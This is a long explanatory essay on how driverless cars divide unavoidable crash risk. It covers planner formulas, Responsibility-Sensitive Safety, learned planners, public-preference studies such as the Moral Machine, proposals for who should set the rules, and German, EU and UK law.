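The point values contain moral choices. Li and Okhrin deduct 10 points for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. The reward therefore counts hitting a person as no worse than leaving the road. The separate risk cost may correct for this, but a company that used only the reward would be building that comparison into its cars.

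EthicAR is still far from ready for use in a real car. Li and Okhrin assumed that it could accurately detect everything around it. They calculated the risks to pedestrians and cyclists from the paths these people later took, with some random error added, but a car on a street can't know those paths in advance.

Another approach is to let people judge the car's choices. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 imaginary crashes in which the car could stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They described each with 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians were in each direction. The program chose once per crash and never controlled a car, even in a simulator.

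Two college raters compared pairs of choices and picked the more ethical one. From their answers, a model learned to score each choice, on the assumption that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The program then learned to choose actions with high scores. Mbrice and colleagues compared its choices with those that would hit the fewest pedestrians. The program made the fewest-pedestrian choice in 42.5% of test cases when trained on the raters' preferences, and in up to 90.3% when trained without them. The researchers concluded that it had learned the raters' preference for self-sacrifice, and for doing nothing over actively redirecting harm.

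That conclusion is doubtful. Swerving left was the correct answer in half of the 200 crashes, so a program that always swerved left would have scored about 50%. The trained program did swerve right, but never left. People who dislike redirecting harm should object to swerving in either direction. A fault in the scoring model therefore seems a better explanation, unless the scenarios happened to put self-sacrifice on the right.

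The researchers acknowledge that two raters are too few to represent people in general. They also trained a version, which they called Kantian, to always stay on course, and it learned to do so. They used it only to check that the training worked, since a program that ignored its surroundings would have done just as well.

### Rules that rank nobody

Engineers can also try to avoid comparing people's risks. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, set out the distance rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The minimum gap behind another vehicle is

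d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

where v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front vehicles, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest possible acceleration during that time, b is the least braking it will then apply, and B is the hardest the front vehicle might brake.

If both vehicles are travelling at 30 mph, ρ is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 2, 6 and 8 m/s², the car must stay about 13 metres back. If engineers instead assume that the front vehicle never brakes harder than 6 m/s², the required gap falls to about 9 metres. The shorter gap lets more traffic through but could be too short if the front vehicle has unusually good brakes.

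Other rules cover cutting in, right of way and places with limited visibility. Near parked vans, for example, a safe speed depends on how fast engineers assume a child might run out. Each assumption divides risk between the people who benefit from faster traffic and those who might get hurt, even though the rules don't compare one person's risk with another's.

The rules also require a car to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. In the trolley case, swerving would cause another crash, so the rules don't require it. The car can brake and hit the five without counting them. A ban on endangering uninvolved people would give much the same result, though these rules are based on an idea of blame.

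Chris Gerdes and his colleagues at Stanford start from the obligations that human drivers already have. Drivers must follow traffic law and owe other road users a duty of care, which means taking reasonable care not to hurt them. According to Stanford HAI, Gerdes argues that this social contract should also apply to automated vehicles, and that this would essentially solve the trolley problem.

In the three-trajectory example, a car that followed this approach would probably brake. Steering at a cyclist who was riding lawfully would breach the duty owed to her, and the lower total risk wouldn't excuse it. Courts and drivers already understand this approach, which gives it an advantage over a new formula.

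But engineers would still have to decide how much risk is "reasonable", because swerving left puts the cyclist at a risk of only 0.02 and ordinary driving also puts cyclists at some risk. The duty also starts long before an emergency. Driving too fast to stop for people round a bend, for example, may breach it before there is any choice of whom to hit.

Traffic law sometimes conflicts with good driving, too. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving about a car stuck behind a cyclist. The passenger has a meeting to get to and the oncoming lane is empty, but the car can't legally cross the solid double yellow line.

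The specialists consistently put safety first but were flexible about the law, depending on the circumstances. Suryana and colleagues used the interviews to develop a framework that allows limited departures from a rule when following it strictly would undermine important values. Many sensible people drive this way, but somebody has to specify which departures are acceptable for the software.

Under international guidelines, developers can measure a car against a "competent and careful" human driver. Suryana and colleagues point out that the test cases for this benchmark, such as a vehicle cutting in, are ethically simple because everyone benefits if the car avoids a crash. Developers can use the benchmark to show that a car responds well to danger, but not whether it divides unavoidable risk fairly.

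### What companies disclose

No driverless taxi company appears to have published the weights its planner gives to different people's risk, or said that it uses any. In The Wall Street Journal's *How Will Self Driving Cars Learn to Make Life and Death Choices* (2024), Waymo's David Margines emphasised prevention, saying that software avoids many of the problems that lead to crashes because it doesn't speed, drink or get tired. Waymo's record supports him, but his answer doesn't cover what the car does when prevention fails.

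Waymo has revealed more about its planner's priorities in its recall notices on construction zones and school buses. But these notices describe faulty priorities, so we can learn little from them about the ones that remain.

Tesla has been more open about how its planner learns. Teslarati reports that Ashok Elluswamy, a Tesla vice-president, wrote that "self-driving cars are constantly subject to mini-trolley problems". He gave the example of a car that can either drive through a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. Tesla trains one neural network on recordings of human driving to do everything from interpreting camera images to controlling the car. Elluswamy says the network learns human values in the process.

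### Trade-offs that no one wrote down

A network that learns from human driving can divide risk without any line of code that mentions it. In the simplest version, engineers show the network a recorded scene, compare its planned path with the human driver's, and adjust the network to reduce

error = Σ (planned position − driver's position)²

The formula has no terms for pedestrians, cyclists, passengers or the probability of injury. But if the recorded drivers usually stay close to cyclists to keep away from lorries, the network will learn to do the same.

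An observer can still work out what such behaviour implies. In the earlier example of a car between a cyclist and a lorry, moving from the middle towards the lorry would prevent 0.5 cyclist injuries per 10 million passes but cause 0.9 more passenger injuries. Moving towards the cyclist instead would prevent 0.2 passenger injuries but cause one more cyclist injury. A car that always drives in the middle therefore behaves as though injuring a cyclist were between 0.2 and 1.8 times as bad as injuring a passenger, even if nobody chose those numbers and the engineers do not know them.

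Human driving is also a questionable source of values. Drivers speed, pass cyclists too closely and overtake stopped school buses, as five did in Austin. Engineers can remove bad examples from the recordings, but they then have to decide which ones are bad. The recordings also contain very few forced choices, so the network's behaviour in a forced choice depends on how it generalises from ordinary driving. Even when a recording does include one, a driver who swerves in a panic may not be showing what he values.

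With an explicit formula like the Munich program's, outsiders can at least see and debate the weights. A car's behavior may still be hard to predict, because the risks the formula compares also come from a neural network.

Engineers can test a learned planner by running it on thousands of versions of the same scene. They could start with the two pedestrians and the cyclist, block the left side, and raise the cyclist's risk from zero until the car brakes instead of swerving right. If braking exposes the pedestrians to a total risk of 0.20 and the car switches when the cyclist's risk reaches 0.05, the planner gives the cyclist's risk four times the weight of theirs. The same planner might switch at 0.15 on another street or after the next update, because nothing in its training requires it to be consistent.

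## What the public says it wants

A company could choose the weights in its planner by asking future passengers and pedestrians. Since at least 2015, psychologists have asked the public what a driverless car should do in an unavoidable crash. Most people want the car to save the greater number, but many of their other answers depend on how the question is worded or whether they imagine themselves in the car.

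### Approving of a rule and buying the car

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of 1,928 Americans in all, which *Science* published in 2016. In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its only passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but support was strong when the sacrifice would save five or more.

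The participants were much less keen to own such a car. Some imagined riding with a family member, and on average they still rated the sacrifice as more moral than not. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would make it was 19 on a scale up to 100, compared with 50 for a car that put its passengers first. Other participants divided 100 points between different algorithms. They gave the self-sacrificing one a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

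This is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Rahwan told MIT News that if everyone chose the protective car, the result would be "a tragedy". A law requiring the same rule in every car would solve the problem, but most participants didn't want one. Even when the car could save ten pedestrians, their agreement with legally enforcing the sacrifice averaged about 40 out of 100. Their median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

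Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that a law requiring driverless cars to minimise harm could increase deaths by delaying a safer technology. It very probably would if people acted on their answers. If driverless cars cut America's 42,000 annual road deaths by 80%, 8,400 would remain. If 1 in 1,000 of those involved a forced choice, a rule that prevented half of them would save about four people a year. But each 1% of driving still done by humans would lead to 336 more deaths a year, so the law would cause more deaths than it prevented if it kept humans driving more than one mile in 8,000.

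But the answers probably exaggerate what people would do. The surveys made buyers think about one particular death, while a real car would face a forced choice about once every 100,000 years, by the earlier estimate. The researchers recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, whose users don't necessarily represent the country, when no company offered the public driverless rides. They warned that early opinion on a new issue might not last.

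People can now ride in a driverless car without buying one, as Waymo's passengers do every day. The company hasn't disclosed whether its planner favours them. This suggests that many people will get into a driverless car without knowing whether it favours them, though it doesn't show that they would accept one that might sacrifice them.

The role people imagine for themselves also affects what they want. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, had participants decide as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and their choices differed strongly by role. People tended to protect themselves even when clearly more people were at risk on the other side, though less so as more lives were at stake. A survey that asks everyone to decide as a passenger will therefore get different results from one that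 asks everyone to decide as a pedestrian.

### The Moral Machine

The largest study of these preferences, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), used a website open to anyone to collect 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, a driverless car was about to kill one of two groups of one to five characters, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. A session had 13 dilemmas.

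The dilemmas varied nine attributes: whether the characters were humans or pets, how many there were, their age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they were crossing legally, whether they were in the car or on the road, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. To isolate one attribute, the researchers averaged over all the others. For age, the effect is

effect = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if old)

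The website decided at random which group was in the car's path, who was in the car and who was crossing legally, so young and old characters had these advantages equally often and they cancelled out. Since one group always dies, the age effect of 0.49 means that visitors spared the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%.

Visitors' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They only weakly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers. Among individual characters, they were most likely to spare babies, girls, boys and pregnant women, and they were less likely to spare criminals than to spare dogs.

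Awad and colleagues used a statistical method to sort the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters by the similarity of their preferences. The Western cluster contained North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster, which contained Latin America, France and some countries with French influence, had a stronger preference for sparing the young, women and people of high status, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. People in countries with a weaker rule of law were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

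These are mostly differences in how strong a preference is. For example, visitors favoured women over men in nearly all countries. The estimates are also much less precise for small countries than for the world. If 101 people each finished one session, they would make about 200 choices that focused on age. An effect of 0.49 based on those choices would have a margin of error of about 0.12, compared with less than 0.002 worldwide.

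Visitors to the website chose to take part, and collecting forty million decisions doesn't correct for that. The researchers say the visitors are probably close to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in driverless cars. They acknowledge that the sample may not represent any country's population and that policymakers should not treat the results as the final word. They also assumed in the dilemmas that the car could identify everyone perfectly and that anyone it hit was certain to die.

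### When people can choose equal treatment

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that a car should ignore people's sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this made people look more willing to discriminate than they are. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, in samples chosen to resemble each country's population. Some participants had to say which group a car should kill, and others could also choose to treat both groups equally.

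Among participants given only two options, 87.7% chose to save women over men. When the others were also offered equal treatment, 97.9% chose it. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer, where most still wanted the car to save more. The criticism therefore doesn't undermine the preference that matters most for the opening case.

The original researchers replied in the same journal that the wording unfairly favoured the third option, "treat equally", because only the other two mentioned killing. They said an equally accurate version would be "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording on another 843 people, in which the car decided whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment was still high, but on half the questions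 it was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than with the original wording. A narrow majority, 53.1%, now wanted the car to favour people who obeyed the law.

"Treat equally" also doesn't tell a car what to do. If it must hit either a man or a woman, it can stay on course, choose at random or alternate from one crash to the next, and all of these ignore their sex. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, gave 102 people these concrete rules instead of a general promise of equality. The share who chose an impartial option has fallen as the options have become more specific:

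| Impartial option | Man or woman | Child or elderly person |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide whom to kill without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The samples differ, so wording may not explain the whole decline. Still, most people in all three samples were willing to ignore sex, but they disagreed about age. In the newest study a majority would save the child, though with 102 participants the margin of error is about ten points. Germany's ethics commission rejected any distinction by age, so official guidance and public opinion may conflict here.

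Paulo and colleagues also found that people liked some impartial rules more than others. They chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating. But staying on course can kill more people than necessary. In one of the paper's examples, a car will kill a mother and child if it goes straight on, and only one of them if it swerves either way. A sensible impartial rule would first reduce the number of deaths and then perhaps choose at random between the mother and the child.

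The original researchers had a further reply to Bigman and Gray. Visitors who thought age irrelevant could simply have ignored it, and if everyone had done so, the effect of age would have been zero. That is true, but the measured effect still leaves room for a lot of impartial choices. Suppose a share s of the choices spared the young because of their age, and the rest ignored age and spared the young half of the time. Then

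effect = [s + (1 − s)/2] − (1 − s)/2 = s

An effect of 0.49 could therefore arise even if age did not affect 51% of the choices. That is within the range in the table, so the two sides' results on age are closer than they look.

The team also had unpublished answers from 585,531 visitors who, after playing, had set a slider for each attribute, with the middle meaning equal treatment. Equality was the most common position for sex, fitness and social status, but not for age, number, species or obeying the law. The result for social status differed from the dilemmas, where visitors had favoured high-status characters. The slider answers are useful because people could choose equality without any loaded wording. However, the sliders often started near the preference implied by each visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced their answers.

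### Language models and the same dilemmas

A chatbot's answers to the Moral Machine's dilemmas don't show how a driverless car would act. The chatbot gets a written description that states who everyone is and who will die, and it answers in words, while a car's planning software has to turn uncertain positions and speeds into steering and braking within a fraction of a second. The Moral Machine is also famous enough that the chatbot may have learned from articles about its results.

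### Small risks instead of certain deaths

Real drivers almost never choose between certain deaths. In *How Should Autonomous Cars Drive?*, Meder, Fleischhut and colleagues (2019) studied how 1,638 people judged critical situations where the probabilities of harm were either known or unknown. According to *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not that gave the best result. This is close to Davnall's advice to brake in a straight line. But more people favoured swerving when the probabilities were unknown, which is when Davnall's argument against swerving is strongest.

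People respond to the size of a risk when they know it. In the experiments reported in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, people were more likely to want the car to save pedestrians when the pedestrians were in greater danger. The pedestrians' risk did not have to be as high as the driver's for people to put the pedestrians first.

The lane-position experiment mentioned earlier came closest to everyday driving. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, let 1,807 people in Germany choose among 99 positions for a driverless car. Participants knew that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. When one neighbouring car held five people and the other held one, participants moved an empty driverless car roughly ten positions towards the car holding one person.

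That may seem a small adjustment for five lives against one, but it could be the right one. Suppose the risk of hitting each neighbour rises exponentially as the car gets closer to it. If the car moves a distance x away from the vehicle with n₁ people and towards the one with n₂, then

expected deaths ∝ n₁e^(−kx) + n₂e^(kx), which is lowest at x = ln(n₁/n₂) / 2k

where k measures how steeply the risk rises. If it rises steeply, even a car that counts every life equally should move only a little. Participants saw the risks as coloured bars without numbers, so their answers don't reveal how much weight they gave to each life.

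Participants also chose almost the same positions when they imagined themselves inside the driverless car, even though moving away from the middle raised their own risk of death. This seems to contradict the 2015 surveys, in which people wanted their own cars to protect them. Krügel and Uhl ran a follow-up to check that people had understood the task, and 92% of its 108 participants knew that the middle was safest for them.

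A plausible explanation is that people will take a small risk for others but won't accept certain death. Someone may run into a burning building to save a child if they have a good chance of getting out. It is also easy to be generous when the car is imaginary, so Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the test with participants who lose money whenever "their" car crashes.

*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025), a later study of nearly 11,000 people, found strikingly similar choices across eight countries. Most people considered both how likely a crash was and how bad it would be. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes for one international rule, but the task left out age, sex and social status, on which the Moral Machine's country clusters had differed.

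### Testing common sense

Some researchers think the public should not be asked about dilemmas at all. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* argues that these cases are too contrived to inform engineering or policy. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* (De Freitas, Censi and colleagues, 2021) proposes instead testing whether cars behave sensibly in ordinary traffic. Examiners presume that a person who passes a driving test has enough common sense to cope with situations the test didn't include. The researchers say that this probably shouldn't be presumed of a driverless car.

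People want driverless cars to drive in a way that is safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable, according to Inside Autonomous Vehicles. "Uniform" means that the car treats similar situations alike, and "explainable" means that people can understand why it acted as it did. The researchers suggest a hierarchy, such as safety first, traffic rules second and traffic flow third, but a car must also be able to determine when to depart from it and by how much.

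Tests like these could have caught many of driverless cars' past failures. A Waymo that tries to overtake police cars holding back traffic is neither predictable nor reasonable, and examiners could fail it without deciding how to value lives. But the principle of "safety first" leaves open whose safety comes first. A car could look sensible passing close to a cyclist or close to a lorry, though the two choices divide the risk very differently. Common-sense tests are a better use of most testing time than trolley cases, but someone still has to decide how to share risk.

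### From what people prefer to what a car should do

Even a perfect survey could only show what people want. To conclude that cars should act on those wishes, we would also have to believe that the majority is right or entitled to decide. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that makes visitors choose between black and white people. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but this would not mean that people wanted racist cars, and it would be wrong to build them even if they did.

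Majorities can also contradict themselves. Suppose a car can brake, swerve left or swerve right, and the public consists of three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Brake | Swerve right | Swerve left |
| B | Swerve right | Swerve left | Brake |
| C | Swerve left | Brake | Swerve right |

If two-thirds of people prefer braking to swerving right, two-thirds prefer swerving right to swerving left, and two-thirds prefer swerving left to braking, then whatever the car does, most people would prefer a different option. The Moral Machine's data may not contain such a loop, but finding a majority for each pair of options doesn't rule one out.

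Surveys are better evidence of what people will put up with. Awad and colleagues think governments need not follow public opinion about saving children, but that a government that gives children no special protection should be able to explain why, and should expect a strong backlash when a car in a forced choice kills a child. This advice is useful whatever the right rule is. Surveys can also help choose between morally acceptable options, such as how long passengers should wait behind a cyclist before the car overtakes.

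Krügel and Uhl suggest giving the public a larger role by training cars on the judgements of the people the cars affect, perhaps gathered by a popular vote. Drivers in a hurry act on their own interests, but a car could follow principles they had chosen calmly beforehand. To justify this, Krügel and Uhl draw on the idea that it is acceptable to impose a risk on people who have agreed to it.

It's an attractive idea, but a majority vote doesn't mean everyone has agreed. If most voters travel by car and few cycle, the majority could vote for cars to keep further from lorries and closer to cyclists. Cyclists who voted against this would bear the extra risk without having agreed to it, just as they would if a company had chosen the setting in private. Somebody would therefore have to decide, before any vote, which risks a majority may impose on other people.

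## Who sets the rule

Long before cars drove themselves, lawyers were considering drivers who cannot avoid killing somebody. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a motorist who can steer but not stop, and has people ahead, to the left and to the right. Kohler concluded that a court could not punish the motorist for killing one of them if driving straight on would have killed others. In 1951 another German lawyer, Hans Welzel, described a railway official who diverts a runaway goods wagon from a full passenger train and kills three workmen. Welzel didn't think the official was culpable.

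Both men were deciding whether to excuse one person after an emergency. Nobody had approved the motorist's choice in advance, and the next motorist could steer the other way. A fleet's rule needs more than an excuse, because somebody adopts it calmly, it governs every car, and it endangers people who never agreed to it. Pedestrians can't opt out by declining the company's terms of service, so whoever sets the rule needs some authority over people who have no dealings with the company.

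### Owners

Jason Millar, a Canadian philosopher, argued in 2014 that the people who use a driverless car should have a say in its ethics. He drew on medicine, where a doctor needs a patient's consent even when the doctor knows best. In his view, neither an engineer nor a company should decide for passengers whether their car would sacrifice them.

The comparison works well for the passenger's own life. But a patient's consent covers only what doctors do to that patient, and doesn't let them take a kidney from the person in the next bed. Likewise, a passenger can agree to hit a wall, but he can't agree on a cyclist's behalf that the car should hit her.

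The Italian legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" in 2017. The passenger could turn it from altruistic, through impartial, to egoistic. In a simplified version, the car would pick the trajectory with the lowest value of

w × passengers' risk + (1 − w) × everyone else's risk

where w is 0 at the altruistic end, 1/2 in the middle and 1 at the egoistic end. In the earlier example with three trajectories, swerving left gave the passenger a risk of 0.06 and the people outside a total of 0.12. Swerving right put the whole risk, 0.15, on a cyclist. The car would swerve left if w were below one third and right if it were above. The passenger's setting would therefore decide whether the cyclist faced a risk of 0.02 or 0.15.

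The knob is legally attractive because it gives the choice back to an identifiable person whom a court can judge. But someone who chooses a setting at leisure can't claim to have acted on reflex, so he deserves much less sympathy than Kohler's motorist. The American philosopher Patrick Lin opposed adjustable settings from the start, in *Here's a Terrible Idea* (Lin, 2014).

Driverless taxis make the idea even less practical. Two friends who share a ride may want different settings, and an empty car has no passenger to ask. Letting owners decide would often mean letting companies decide, because companies own most taxis.

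### Makers

The case for letting carmakers set the rule is that their engineers know best what the sensors and brakes can do, and can change a bad rule with one software update. The main objection is that carmakers have a financial incentive to favor passengers over pedestrians, because passengers are their customers.

In 2016, Car and Driver reported that Christoph von Hugo, a safety manager at Mercedes-Benz, had said that if a car can definitely save one person, it should save the one inside. After a public outcry, Daimler, the parent company of Mercedes-Benz, said that the report had misrepresented him and that neither programmers nor automated systems are allowed to weigh the value of human lives.

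The reported remark contained a sensible point about uncertainty, since a car can protect its own passenger more reliably than it can predict what will happen to anyone else. But a harm-minimising rule already accounts for this uncertainty by multiplying each possible harm by its probability, so it is no reason to give the passenger extra weight. Daimler's correction was more acceptable but gave engineers less guidance, because a car that is not allowed to weigh lives against each other still has to brake or swerve.

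Competition could push even a fair-minded company towards protecting passengers. SCL's *Driverless Vehicles and the Moral Algorithm* (2017), an article by the British lawyer Stuart Young, calls for the state to regulate these choices instead of relying on informal self-regulation. Young's main reason is that clear rules would help safer cars spread quickly, but game theory also provides a reason.

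### Why free choice can leave everyone worse off

Gogoll and Müller based their argument for one compulsory setting on the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. The table illustrates the dilemma with invented figures for a person's yearly risk, per million, of dying in a forced choice.

| | Everyone else's car minimises harm | Everyone else's car protects its passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Your car minimises harm | 4 | 7 |
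| Your car protects you | 3 | 6 |

Protecting yourself lowers your yearly risk of death by 1 in a million whatever other people choose, but if everyone does it, everyone's risk is 6 in a million instead of 4. In a country of 300 million people, that means 1,800 deaths a year instead of 1,200.

The extra deaths come from a cost that each person imposes on the others. If a share x of other people choose protection, and the risk rises in a straight line, then

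your risk if you minimise harm = 4 + 3x

your risk if you protect yourself = 3 + 3x

When you set your car to protect you, you lower your own risk by 1 in a million and raise the combined risk of everyone else by 3 in a million. Spread over 300 million people, that increase is too small for anybody to notice. If you alone switch back, you take on the extra risk and barely help any one person. A compulsory setting solves this because everyone gives up the advantage at once.

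Large fleets change the calculation a little. Suppose one company carries a share s of the population and sets all its cars to protect passengers. Each customer's risk falls by 1 because of their own car and rises by 3s because of the company's other cars. If s is more than one third, customers would be safer if their company minimised harm. A very large company might therefore adopt the better rule without a law. But a rider choosing between a company that minimises harm and one that protects its passengers would still be safer in the second company's car, so the first could lose customers.

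One of the argument's assumptions is that everyone is equally likely to be a passenger or a pedestrian, so it gives people who ride everywhere no selfish reason to support the law.

It also assumes that people care only about themselves. With these figures, anyone who gives a stranger's risk more than a third of the weight they give their own would choose to minimise harm anyway. Krügel and Uhl's participants accepted a slightly higher risk to protect a larger group, which suggests that such people may be common.

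The assumption about the size of the harm matters even more. If each person's switch raised the total risk to others by only 0.5, self-protection would be better for everyone, and a compulsory harm-minimising rule would make things worse. Nobody has measured the real figure. If the law put people off driverless cars, as the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggest it might, the extra deaths among human drivers could outnumber the 600 lives saved.

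Finally, the game compares only two settings. It supports having one rule, but it doesn't show whether that rule should allow a car to endanger an uninvolved person.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics setting, whether personal or compulsory. This would spare governments an unpleasant debate. But such a car would still divide risk through its speed and lane position, and the company would probably choose those without consulting anyone outside it.

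### Public bodies that could impose one rule

A legislature has the best claim to bind everyone, because pedestrians, cyclists and passengers can all vote for its members. But politicians are reluctant to set such a rule. According to SCL, members of a British group testing automated cars thought that no minister would ever stand up in Parliament and say it was better to kill one person than another. A legislature can also be slow, and a badly worded law is harder to fix than software.

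A regulator can move faster and employ engineers who understand the evidence. Many people would like one to be in charge. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars and 61% said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. The poll came from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which campaigns for such requirements, and it didn't ask about forced choices. But regulators depend on companies for most of their information, and deciding how much a cyclist's safety counts against a passenger's isn't a technical question.

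Courts have the advantage of a real case, with a victim, witnesses and detailed evidence. They can set a rule indirectly, because a company that loses a lawsuit has a reason to change its software. But they act only after somebody has been hurt, different courts may reach opposite conclusions, and many cases end in private settlements from which other companies learn nothing.

Liability can also give companies a financial reason to choose the wrong rule. American courts base compensation for a death partly on lost earnings. Suppose a court would award $12 million for the death of a surgeon and $2 million for each of five farm workers. A company that cared only about its expected payments would rather hit the five farm workers, because it would pay $10 million instead of $12 million. Although cars can't detect anyone's salary, they can recognise an expensive car, and software tuned to reduce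 insurance claims might learn to avoid hitting one.

Citizens' deliberation is a fourth way to give the public control. Organisers pick people by lot, let them question experts and one another, and ask for a recommendation. Ireland used a citizens' assembly of this kind to consider its abortion law before the 2018 referendum. Unlike people answering 13 dilemmas on a website, a panel on driverless cars could hear from a blind pedestrian, an emergency doctor and an engineer before it voted.

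A small panel can easily leave out the people a rule would affect most. If 1% of the population uses a wheelchair, a random panel of 100 will have no wheelchair users 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), so organisers should reserve some places for such groups. The panel also cannot bind anyone, so it is best used to advise a legislature, which may find it easier to pass an uncomfortable rule once ordinary people have recommended it.

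### What German law says about weighing lives

Germany has gone further than most countries, and its law starts from a ruling on hijacked aircraft. After the attacks of September 2001, parliament allowed the armed forces to shoot down aircraft that hijackers meant to use as weapons. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) held that this violated the right to life together with the guarantee of human dignity, insofar as it affected innocent people on board. The court's press release, *Authorisation to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006), adds that the federal government also lacked the power to make such a law.

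The judges rejected the argument that the passengers were about to die anyway. The ruling is therefore stricter than most answers to the trolley problem, in which the lone workman would have lived if the trolley had not been diverted. Von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, explains how the same idea might apply to cars: if the law allowed algorithms to decide who lives and who dies, people could think it endorsed the view that some lives are worth less than others.

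But a rule that counts each person once doesn't treat anybody's life as worth less. Another difference is that a missile kills the people on board deliberately and almost certainly, while a swerve only puts someone at risk. The soldiers would also have known which people they were about to kill, whereas a programmer doesn't know who will be in the road.

These differences divided the German ethics commission in 2017. It prohibited offsetting victims against one another, citing the aircraft judgment, but said that programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission reasoned that if such programming lowers everyone's risk equally, it is in the interest even of the people who are later sacrificed, because nobody knows in advance who they will be. The commission refused to conclude from this that a car may kill one person to save several. But it allowed, with some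 members disagreeing, that a car might minimise the number of victims among people who are all already in immediate danger.

The German parliament avoided the hardest part of this dispute. Its 2021 provisions, now in the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Road Traffic Act; Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909), require a driverless car to have an accident-avoidance system that is designed to avoid and reduce harm, gives human life the highest priority, and doesn't weigh lives by personal characteristics. A 2022 decree, which the ministry also publishes, adds that a car may not put its occupants' safety above that of people outside it. Lawyers sometimes call this the "Mercedes rule".

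| Choice | Ethics commission, 2017 | Statute and decree |
|---|---|---|
| A person or an animal | Protect the person | Protect the person |
| A child or an elderly person | Ignore age | Ignore age |
| A passenger or someone outside | Those who create the risk may not sacrifice the uninvolved | The passenger may not come first |
| Five people or one, all already in danger | Saving the five may be permissible | No explicit rule |
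| Five people in danger or one uninvolved person | May not sacrifice the one | No explicit rule |

The opening case of the trolley problem falls in the last row. The decree requires a car to avoid a collision if it can by emergency braking, or by a swerve that endangers nobody else. Swerving into the one person would endanger someone else, so the decree doesn't require it. But the decree doesn't clearly forbid it, and the statute's general aim of reducing harm might support it. A cautious manufacturer would probably have its cars brake.

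The German statute is more specific about some of the ordinary failures of driverless cars. A car must check any manoeuvre that its remote supervisor orders, and refuse any that would endanger someone. In Austin, a Waymo passed a school bus that was loading children after a remote agent gave the car the wrong answer. A car that met the German requirement should have had another chance to notice the children.

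### Other countries' rules

The European Union also addresses forced choices, but only partly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets technical requirements for approving driverless systems. According to Comenius Blog's *Top priority*, it requires software that faces an unavoidable risk to human life to operate without bias based on personal characteristics. That rules out preferring the young to the old, for example, but doesn't specify whether a car should save five people or one. The Commission amended the regulation in March with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), and both are in force. Germany accepts EU approval in place of its own operating permit, but the car must still meet the German requirements on avoiding accidents.

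In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission recommended managing dilemmas by distributing risk fairly in all driving, so that a car's behaviour in a forced choice would follow from the principles it applies on every trip. This approach fits what is known about how cars plan, because the same software positions a car beside a cyclist and decides whether to swerve. The group also wanted regulators to correct the extra danger that pedestrians and cyclists face. But its recommendations aren't binding, and it didn't specify how much risk is fair.

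Most other rules cover only general safety. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall. The Act contains no rule for choosing between victims, although ministers could add guidance on sharing risk to the principles. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

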